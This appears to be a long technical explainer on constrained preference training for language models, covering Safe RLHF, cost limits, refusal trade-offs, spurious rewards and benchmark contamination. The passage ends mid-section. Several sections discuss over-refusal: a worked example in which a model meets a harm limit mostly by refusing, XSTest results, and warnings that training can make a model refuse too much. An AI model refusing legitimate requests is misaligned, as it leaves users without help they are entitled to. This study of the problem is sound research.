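A reward model combines all of people's reasons for preferring an answer into one number, which causes trouble when the reasons conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and warns of the legal risks. The first is more helpful but also more harmful, so an annotator who has to pick the better one must weigh helpfulness against harm.

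Annotators will disagree about whether a refusal is better than another answer, and the reward model learns only how the votes split. If 60% choose the refusal, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward 0.41 above the other answer's. The gap would be the same if 60% preferred the clearer of two recipes. The developer therefore can't see how much weight safety received in the final score, or change that weight without collecting new labels.

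### The constrained problem

Constrained preference training asks annotators about helpfulness and harm separately. One set of labels trains the reward model $r$, and the other trains a cost model $c$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays under a limit τ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x, y)\big] \le \tau$$

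Dai and colleagues first apply the limit to every answer. They then apply it only to the average, because reinforcement learning cannot practically guarantee the stricter version.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda \tau$$

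The multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against reward. At λ = 2, an answer with one more point of cost needs two more points of reward to score the same. For any fixed λ, the best policy is the exact solution from ordinary RLHF with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward, so it still has the reference model's probabilities as a factor.

Training alternates between two updates. The policy writes answers, and PPO adjusts it towards a higher $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm then compares the recent average cost with the limit and raises λ if the cost is too high or lowers it if there is slack. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

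$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, \big(\text{average cost} - \tau\big)$$

If λ is 1 and the step size α is 0.04, λ rises to 1.08 when the average cost is two points above the limit and falls to 0.92 when the average cost is two points below it.

Their implementation also makes the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, depend on λ. It splits the penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, then divides the combined score by 1 + λ to keep the training steps a similar size. Relative to $r - \lambda c$, the penalty therefore has weight $(1 + \lambda)\beta/2$. When β is 0.1, this weight is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 0.3 for λ = 5. Because λ rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit, a policy that keeps exceeding it is held more tightly to the reference, even if the reference is the source of the harmful answers.

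### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores, so a limit of zero would be arbitrary for a model trained on comparisons alone. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators also label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. For each answer in a pair, the cost model's loss includes the term $-\log \sigma(s \cdot c(x, y))$, where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −1 adds 1.31.

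The reward model and the cost model both started from LLaMA-7B, the base model that the policy also derives from. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately made them agree with each other more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

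### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

The policy started from Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after SFT on 52,000 instructions and answers. Dai and colleagues say they chose it because it had the basic skills of a chat assistant at a size they could train repeatedly, and because it gave varied answers to the same prompt, some harmful and some not.

The second reason applies to the data as well as the policy, because annotators compared answers written by the model in training. If that model had always complied or always refused, the cost model would have had few contrasts to learn from, and training would have had little safe behaviour to reinforce in the policy.

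In each of three rounds, the team collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO with an adaptive λ. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that had drawn out harmful answers. Each round used the previous round's policy as its reference. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. Many of these prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so 53% is not the rate in ordinary use. Elo ratings from human comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

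To test whether λ had to adapt, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive version. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same solution, so the benefit of adapting λ comes from finding that weight automatically and from adjusting it during a short run.

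Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict less than this design assumes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that PPO with only a helpfulness reward beat the SFT model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF won 76.5%, and PbCRL, a method that infers the constraint from preferences, won 82.1%. The paper's explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness often go together in language, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robot control.

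Safe RLHF also had a higher win rate on helpfulness than plain PPO (79.4% vs. 72.5%). Adding a constraint can't raise the best value an objective can reach, so the PPO run probably stopped short of its optimum or stayed closer to the reference model.

### Whether safety arrives as help or as refusal

A model can meet a limit on harm by giving safe, useful answers or by refusing. Suppose a prompt has one harmful answer, one safe and useful answer, and one refusal, and that β is 1 and the cost limit is 0. Models A and B both start with a 60% chance of giving the harmful answer, but most of A's remaining 40% is on the refusal, while most of B's is on the useful answer.

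| Answer | Reward | Cost | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Refusal | 0 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The average cost is zero when exactly half of the answers are harmful. For A, this requires

$$0.6\, e^{2 - \lambda} = 0.1\, e^{1 + \lambda} + 0.3\, e^{\lambda}$$

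which gives a λ of about 1.02. For B, the same calculation gives about 0.79. Without the constraint, training would have raised the share of harmful answers to 89% for A and 83% for B.

Both models meet the limit, but B gives the safe and helpful answer almost twice as often. The difference remains under a stricter limit of −0.9. Both models then give harmful answers 5% of the time, but A helps 45% of the time and refuses 50%, while B helps 85% and refuses 10%.

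The multiplier λ cannot change the split between refusals and safe, helpful answers, because both have the same cost. Only their difference in reward changes the odds between them, here by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor would be about 22,000, and refusals would almost disappear from both models if training found the helpful answer. The starting model therefore matters most when β is large, when the reward model scores refusals nearly as high as safe, helpful answers, or when the starting model hardly ever writes such answers.

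The cost model can also affect which answer training favors. If it gave the refusal a cost of −2 instead of −1, a λ of 1 would cancel the helpful answer's reward advantage. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, addresses this in its safety labels. On a scale from −3 to 3, a bare refusal scores 0 or 1, and an answer that warns the user and gives guidance scores 2 or 3.

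SFT before constrained training can shift the starting probabilities in either direction. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) puts a constraint on each training example during SFT and uses unsafe prompts paired with standard refusals. Such examples make a model more like A. A developer who wants a model like B also needs examples that answer the legitimate part of a risky question.

### Averages that permit individual harms

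A limit on average cost can be met even when half of the answers are harmful, because the safe answers' negative costs offset the harmful answers' positive ones. For example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, well under a limit of zero, but the second is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

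RePO replaces each cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so a very safe answer cannot offset a harmful one. It splits each training batch in two, training the policy on reward alone for safe answers and on a mixture of reward and cost for unsafe ones. The weight λ rises, up to a cap, whenever the batch contains harmful answers, and it never falls.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO starting from Alpaca-7B and from a Llama 3.2 3B model that they had fine-tuned on the Alpaca examples. They used the public reward and cost models from the first Safe RLHF round. They compared RePO with methods including SACPO, which applies DPO to safety and helpfulness one after the other.

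| Start and method | Change in average reward | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT only | – | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | +0.16 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF's policy from Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, but 9% of its answers had a cost above zero, which marks them as harmful. RePO left fewer harmful answers from both starting models. The cost model's percentages make the policies look safer than they are, because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers as safe, though it judged a partly different set of prompts.

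SACPO depended much more on the starting checkpoint than RePO did. One possible reason is that models descended from Alpaca-7B generated the answers in the preference data. DPO on those pairs would suit Alpaca-7B better than Llama 3.2, whereas PPO and RePO train on the policy's own answers. Tuning may also have differed, because Peng and colleagues trained the Llama versions of SACPO and Safe RLHF themselves but used the developers' released models for the Alpaca versions.

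The Llama runs also used reward and cost models built on a much older model with a different vocabulary. GPT-4 still rated three times as many answers safe after RePO as before, so a cost model can sometimes help train a policy built on a different base model.

RePO doesn't remove the influence of the starting model either. In the worked example, a very large penalty on positive costs would eliminate the harmful answer. Model A would then help 48% of the time and refuse 52%, compared with 89% and 11% for model B.

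*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two other variants that address different weaknesses of the average. HC-RLHF replaces the condition on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, which helps when a measured average might be below the limit by luck. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a low average can hide rare but severe failures.

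### Errors in the cost model

All of these guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, which can differ from actual harm. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it rated an answer as unsafe when the answer told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith instead of picking the lock. It rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were.

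A change in the kind of prompt is a more likely cause than the pairwise training, which Pandit and colleagues blame. On its own test data, the cost model classified between 85% and 96% of answers correctly, depending on the round. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons outweigh the safety labels, because $k$ answers to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. But Safe RLHF's loss includes the safety labels of both answers in every pair, so the labels are not outnumbered.

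The replacement for the old cost model is a classifier built on Llama 2 7B Chat and trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with sensitive words. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers far more closely on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On a score that combines correct answers and correct refusals, the Safe RLHF policy's responses received 0.89 from human reviewers, 0.91 from the new classifier and 0.07 from the old cost model.

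Human judges also found that the Safe RLHF policy correctly answered 221 of the 250 harmless prompts, so it did not refuse indiscriminately. This is what one would expect from the worked example for a starting model like Alpaca-7B, which had never had preference training towards refusals.

### When λ oscillates

The multiplier λ rises as long as the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy reaches the limit and then keeps pushing the cost down. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls until the policy drifts back towards harmful answers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that such updates may circle the solution, or even spiral away from it, while their average converges to it. Developers deploy the last policy, so a good average over the run doesn't ensure that the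 deployed policy is good.

The smallest example has two possible answers, and the constraint allows the higher-reward one at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives that answer exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference policy, but ordinary updates still fail to converge to it.

The remedy is to update λ using the trend in the cost as well as its level. If $g_t$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit at step $t$, the update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. When the excess falls from 3 points to 1, this gives −1, so λ begins to fall while the policy is still over the limit. Li and colleagues prove that a version of this method, which also looks ahead when updating the policy, converges to the solution in an idealised setting, but for real networks they prove only that it ends up near the solution.

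The proofs assume that the reference model gives every allowed answer at least some minimum probability. A language model always satisfies this in theory, but some allowed answers are too improbable for the policy to find by sampling.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the public Safe RLHF models. It met the safety constraint and achieved higher reward than ordinary updates. They deliberately chose settings that would destabilise the ordinary method, with a policy learning rate about five times that of the original Safe RLHF runs and a step size for λ at least twelve times as large. The result shows that the method tolerates aggressive settings, but not that it outperforms Safe RLHF with well-chosen settings.

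Ji and colleagues found that unrestricted updates to λ could make their image models collapse, so they set an upper bound on it. In their runs, λ quickly rose to the bound and stayed there while harmful answers became rarer. λ then oscillated as the cost hovered near its limit, and finally fell to zero. When λ was fixed, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish.

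Pandit and colleagues remove the updates altogether. They keep λ fixed and charge the policy only when its average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

The developer no longer has to find the exact value of λ. For model A in the worked example, any fixed λ above 1.02 gives the same solution as the constrained problem. That solution still contains 50% harmful answers, because the penalty applies to the average. The guarantee in the paper's title is that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards up to 10 and an ε of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate value, and no training run is certain to find the optimal policy.

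The study kept Safe RLHF's setup for training the policy and compared the results on 1,172 prompts. Human judges preferred the new policy to Safe RLHF in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Against SACPO, the figure for harmlessness was 52%. The new policy used a different cost model and a different penalty from Safe RLHF, so the comparison between them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

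### Cheaper ways to apply a constraint

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a full reinforcement learning run, and changing the safety limit means repeating the run. SafeDPO avoids reinforcement learning by building the constraint into a supervised loss. *Every Sample Counts* notes that DPO-style losses, slightly modified to handle safety labels, can match or often beat reinforcement learning. The results for SACPO are more mixed. With GPT-4 as the judge, it produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF when the starting model was Alpaca-7B, but far fewer when it was Llama 3.2 3B.

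Chittepu and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and apply the constraint when the model answers. Their method, LARA, uses the fact that only one number is unknown once the reward model, cost model and reference are fixed. The right λ minimises

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\Big] + \lambda \tau$$

The slope of this function is τ minus the average cost of the best policy at that λ. Since the average cost never rises as λ increases, a binary search can find the λ at which the cost equals the limit. If the reference already meets the limit after the reward adjustment, λ is 0. Chittepu and colleagues estimate the function from several sampled answers to each of a small set of prompts, then use best-of-N sampling with $r - \lambda c$ as the score.

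The LARA experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, both after SFT on the Alpaca examples. For Llama, the search gave a λ of 0.6. With λ at zero, best-of-N picked very harmful answers, and a λ of 2 made answers less helpful with little gain in safety. Scored by public reward and cost models, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance, so full training still had an advantage. LARA also moves some of the computation from training to use, because every request requires several answers.

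GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models, so it may have been rating general quality in both scores.

The same calculation can help a developer choose a checkpoint before any training:

1. Sample answers from each candidate to a set of risky prompts, and score them with the planned reward and cost models.
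2. Search for the λ that meets the limit at the planned β.
3. Give each sampled answer a weight of $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$, and rescale the weights for each prompt to add up to one.
4. Add up the weights of the harmful answers, the safe and helpful ones, and the refusals.

With 100 samples split 60, 10 and 30, this reproduces the result for model A. If every sampled answer is above the limit, no value of λ will help, and the model needs SFT on safe answers first. The forecast describes the exact solution, which a short training run may not reach.

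### One old starting model behind most of the evidence

Alpaca-7B is the starting policy in Safe RLHF, in the fixed-penalty experiments that copy its setup, in the test of optimistic updates and in half of the RePO results. The Llama and Qwen models in the RePO and LARA studies are newer, but their SFT used the same 52,000 examples as Alpaca's. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from Pythia 70M but also used Safe RLHF's preference data. Several of these studies also share Safe RLHF's reward or cost models, so a weakness in those models could affect all of their results in the same way.

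The main exceptions are the image models in Safe RLHF-V. GPT-4o compared each trained model with its starting checkpoint on five test sets, with these average win rates:

| Starting checkpoint | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |

Before constrained training, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to Ji and colleagues' own prompts 57% of the time and Qwen2-VL 28%. The training improved both models, which suggests the method doesn't need a starting model as evenly divided between safe and unsafe answers as Alpaca-7B. The win rates don't show how often the trained models refused legitimate requests.

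Unlike Alpaca-7B, a current chat checkpoint may already refuse most harmful requests, so its average cost can be under the limit before training begins. The multiplier then falls towards zero, and the run becomes ordinary preference training unless the policy becomes more harmful. The constraint does not reduce unnecessary refusals.

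## Judging the result against the starting checkpoint

A model can score much higher after training without learning anything from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model that specialises in mathematics. The model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500 with its default prompt, and 70.8% after 300 steps of reinforcement learning in which a coin toss decided every reward. Without this training, it reached 64.4% when made to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

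Most of that gain was therefore available without any training. Before crediting a gain to preference training, a developer needs to know how well the starting checkpoint does with a good prompt and with several attempts, and whether the same recipe works on another model family.

### A fair score for the starting checkpoint

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 19 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5 base models, which had not learned it in pretraining. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought it back to its score without the template.

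Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had understated the starting model's score, and some trained models scored below the starting model when it was measured correctly. Likely causes of the low starting scores include the wrong answer format, an unsuitable sampling temperature and a short output limit. The comparison is a little harsh, because some official Qwen scores come from prompts with worked examples. But adding a few examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, so training presented as improving reasoning should at least raise scores more than the examples do.

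The scoring program can also inflate the measured gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the outputs of three 7-billion-parameter base models and four existing models trained from them with verifiable rewards. The base models usually stated their choice in a sentence, while the trained models more often put it in the answer box that math benchmarks use. On three general multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with commonly used scoring programs, but only 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that also read answers stated in the text.

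Checking the full answers with language models also indicated that most of the gain came from format. The effect nearly disappeared for a pair of 32-billion-weight models in which the base model already put its answers in a box when asked. Lyu chose which scoring programs to use for each test, so these are not the gains that the models' developers published.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by trying several prompts on both models, using separate validation questions to choose the best prompt for each, and scoring both with the same program. Reading 50 answers that the program marked wrong will show whether it marks correct answers wrong.

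### Best-of-N as a baseline

The starting checkpoint should also get several attempts, with the reward model picking the best. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give a way to work out how many attempts make a fair comparison. They replace an answer's reward with its rank $q$ among the starting model's own answers to the prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The exact solution then multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{q/\beta}$, and best-of-N multiplies it by $q^{N-1}$, apart from rescaling. For highly ranked answers, the two nearly coincide when

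$$N = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the best possible policy is therefore close to best-of-11. Its average answer outranks 90% of the starting model's answers, compared with 92% for best-of-11. A trained policy that only matches best-of-11 is useful because it needs one attempt instead of eleven. But it has probably learned to select among answers the checkpoint could already write. If the policy falls well short of best-of-11, the run may have stopped too early. People or a second reward model should judge both sets of answers, as in the test before training.

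Wu and colleagues used a stricter version of this test on newly generated arithmetic problems. The trained model had to beat the highest true reward among 16 attempts by the starting model. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not.

### Starting from a finished chat model

Matrenok and colleagues object to the common practice of testing a new method by training a released chat model on a narrow chat dataset and reporting a higher AlpacaEval 2 score. The model's developers had already balanced many abilities against each other. More training can improve one at the expense of the rest, and a single chat benchmark won't show where the model got worse. The AlpacaEval 2 gains that HyPO and Pre-DPO achieved from Instruct models therefore don't show whether other abilities declined.

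For their experiments, Matrenok and colleagues chose models that had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning. This choice avoids upsetting a balance that someone else tuned, but it would not reveal any regressions. Their chat results consist of reward model scores and AlpacaEval 2, which would not show a loss in mathematics.

There is also a good case for starting from a chat model. A company that already uses one needs to know whether more training improves that model, and a gain from a weaker checkpoint doesn't show this. Even after training, the weaker checkpoint may not match the original chat model, as happened in the Pre-DPO experiments. A chat model may also be less likely to improve by accident. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning gained very little from nearly all the rewards tested, including the meaningless ones. The better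 remedy for unseen regressions is to test the chat model on everything the product relies on, both before and after training.

A project that adds its own SFT stage should still compare its final model with the original checkpoint. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the preferred answers lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Matrenok and colleagues' Llama model from 18.1 to 9.8. The best DPO model scored 39.4, about 30 points above the SFT version but only 21 above the original checkpoint.

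### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same group-relative method and five different rewards:

| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| It was correct | +29.1 points |
| It matched the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| It matched a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss came up heads | +21.4 |
| It contained an answer box with something in it | +13.8 |

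Correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random rewards. Results differed in other model families. OLMo 2 7B gained 15.5 points from correct rewards and almost nothing from the others, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with informative rewards. Two published methods that need few or no labels also worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other models. A team that had tested its recipe only on Qwen could easily have credited the recipe for gains that depended on the checkpoint.

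Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B also wrote code often but did worse with it, and most of its improvement came from no longer writing code. The prompt about Python raised the first model's score by 15 points and lowered the second's by 19.

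### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the model completed the rest word for word:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

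Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, many of which nobody could solve from the text provided. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, its accuracy fell to 2%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random arithmetic expressions it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. This fits contamination, but long decimal calculations are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar split for newer models. Incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen3 8B, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B continued to score low.

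### Competing explanations since 2025

Shao and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the clipping in PPO and group-relative methods. Clipping typically stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than 20%. A token at 0.5 can therefore rise only to 0.6, but the ceiling for a token at 0.85 is 1.02, so clipping never limits its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so this difference could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Their February 2026 revision keeps this explanation.

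Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same Qwen model and saw nearly the reverse. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They think random rewards help models that are already accurate, because those models give few wrong answers that could be rewarded. As evidence against contamination, they show that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. But they note that the Llama model's base and the stronger model both show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the experiment can't rule out contamination.

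*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid memorised questions. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after mid-training began, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later checkpoint's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The accuracy of the answers cannot explain the gaps between the checkpoints, because both learned from the same answers.

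One of those runs raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Anyone who had done only that run, or reported only the best of the 16, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the recipe.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of these gains as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It adds that the studies agree that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

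A control run with shuffled rewards, repeated with a few random seeds, shows how much the real reward adds. The equivalent for DPO is shuffling the labels on the preference pairs. With random labels, the average loss is lowest when the policy's margins equal the reference's, so minimizing it doesn't require the policy to change. If scores still rise in the control run, the preferences did not cause that gain.

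### What the starting checkpoint loses

InstructGPT's alignment tax was an early example of training that improved one ability and damaged others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, measured such losses by training Qwen2.5 7B for reasoning in two ways on the same data:

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
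| MATH-500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Reporting only the math scores would make the two methods look almost equal. Format may account for some of the other differences. In the same study, the Qwen3 4B base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five options, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. Reasoning practice is unlikely to have taught it that much everyday knowledge.

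The training objective itself causes some loss of variety. With rewards based on rank and a β of 0.1, the lower-ranked half of the starting model's answers falls from 50% of output to 0.7% at the optimum. This is welcome if those answers are bad, but it also removes answers that are merely unusual. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts, which is one sign of this loss. For open-ended tasks, a developer can sample 20 answers per prompt from each model and count how many differ in substance.

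Safety behaviour can weaken even when the training data are harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. The safety marker that Maini and colleagues taught only during fine-tuning faded in a similar way.

The KL penalty offers little protection here, because it compares the policy with the reference only on the training prompts. If none of those prompts is harmful, nothing in the objective preserves the model's refusals. A developer can add harmful requests with good answers to the training data, but should test refusals before and after training either way. The test has to be large enough to detect a small change. A rise from 1 to 4 harmful answers in 100 could be chance, but a rise from 5 to 20 in 500 is unlikely to be. The test should also include harmless prompts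 that sound dangerous, since training can make a model refuse too much.

### When preferred answers become less likely

Matrenok and colleagues argue that DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely because it trains only on the difference between them. Even if both answers are better than what the model usually writes, DPO still pushes their probabilities apart.

Their method, QRPO, sets a separate target for each answer, based on its rank $q$:

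$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{q}{\beta} - \log Z, \qquad Z = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

At β = 0.1, QRPO's target leaves the probability unchanged for an answer that outranks 77% of the reference model's answers. Answers with ranks of 0.90 and 0.95 should become 3.7 and 6.1 times as likely, while one in the middle of the ranking should fall to about a fifteenth of its starting probability. QRPO's advantage over DPO depends on the starting checkpoint. With UltraFeedback, QRPO scored 49.8 on AlpacaEval 2 from the Llama checkpoint, compared with 39.4 for DPO, but both scored 38.8 from a Mistral checkpoint.

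A falling probability is a reason to read samples but doesn't prove that the run has failed. The usual remedy, SFT on the preferred answers, works only if those answers are better than what the checkpoint already writes. SFT nearly halved the Llama model's score on UltraFeedback because the preferred answers were worse. Most methods in the study did best on this dataset when the starting checkpoint wrote new answers and a reward model ranked them.

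### Warning signs during training

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | The checkpoint almost never succeeds, or almost always does; the reward model scores its answers nearly alike | Success rate and spread of scores for each prompt |
| Runaway length | The model hasn't learned to end an answer; the preferences favour long answers; β is too low | Share of answers that reach the length limit |
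| Preferred answers becoming less likely | Another model wrote the pairs; the two answers are very similar | Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, separately |
| Early loss of entropy | Too much SFT before training; one format is taking over | Number of different answers per prompt, and pass@64 |

A flat reward can mean the checkpoint came from too early in pretraining. Mao and colleagues found that early OLMo 2 checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so a low starting score alone doesn't mean a run will stay flat.

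A software fault sometimes causes runaway answer length. Matrenok and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, in TRL, a widely used training library. If a developer used the same token for padding and for ending an answer, the SFT code ignored it in both roles, so the model never learned to stop. Some released models have settings that still list the end token from pretraining, so the software fails to recognise the end of a chat answer. If the token is right and answers still grow, as Llama's did in the OctoThinker experiments, the cause may be the base model's tendency to repeat itself.

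Entropy is harder to interpret. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* reports that the first group-relative runs by the developers of DAPO, a later training method, had entropy collapse, noisy rewards and instability. But Chen, Li and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy fell and when it rose. On harder problems, falling entropy could also mean the model was becoming confident in wrong answers. A drop in entropy is most worrying when pass@64 also falls, and the best response then is to go back to an earlier checkpoint or raise β.

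## Starting points in reinforcement learning for control

Researchers developed PPO for control problems, such as making a simulated robot walk, where the policy usually starts from random weights and so has no skills to preserve. Comparing control with language model fine-tuning therefore helps to show which requirements of reinforcement learning are general and which arise only when the policy starts from a pretrained checkpoint.

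Lambert illustrates the classical setting with CartPole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. At each step the policy pushes the cart left or right, and the laws of motion determine the next state. The policy earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, which ends the episode. Training maximises the expected total reward:

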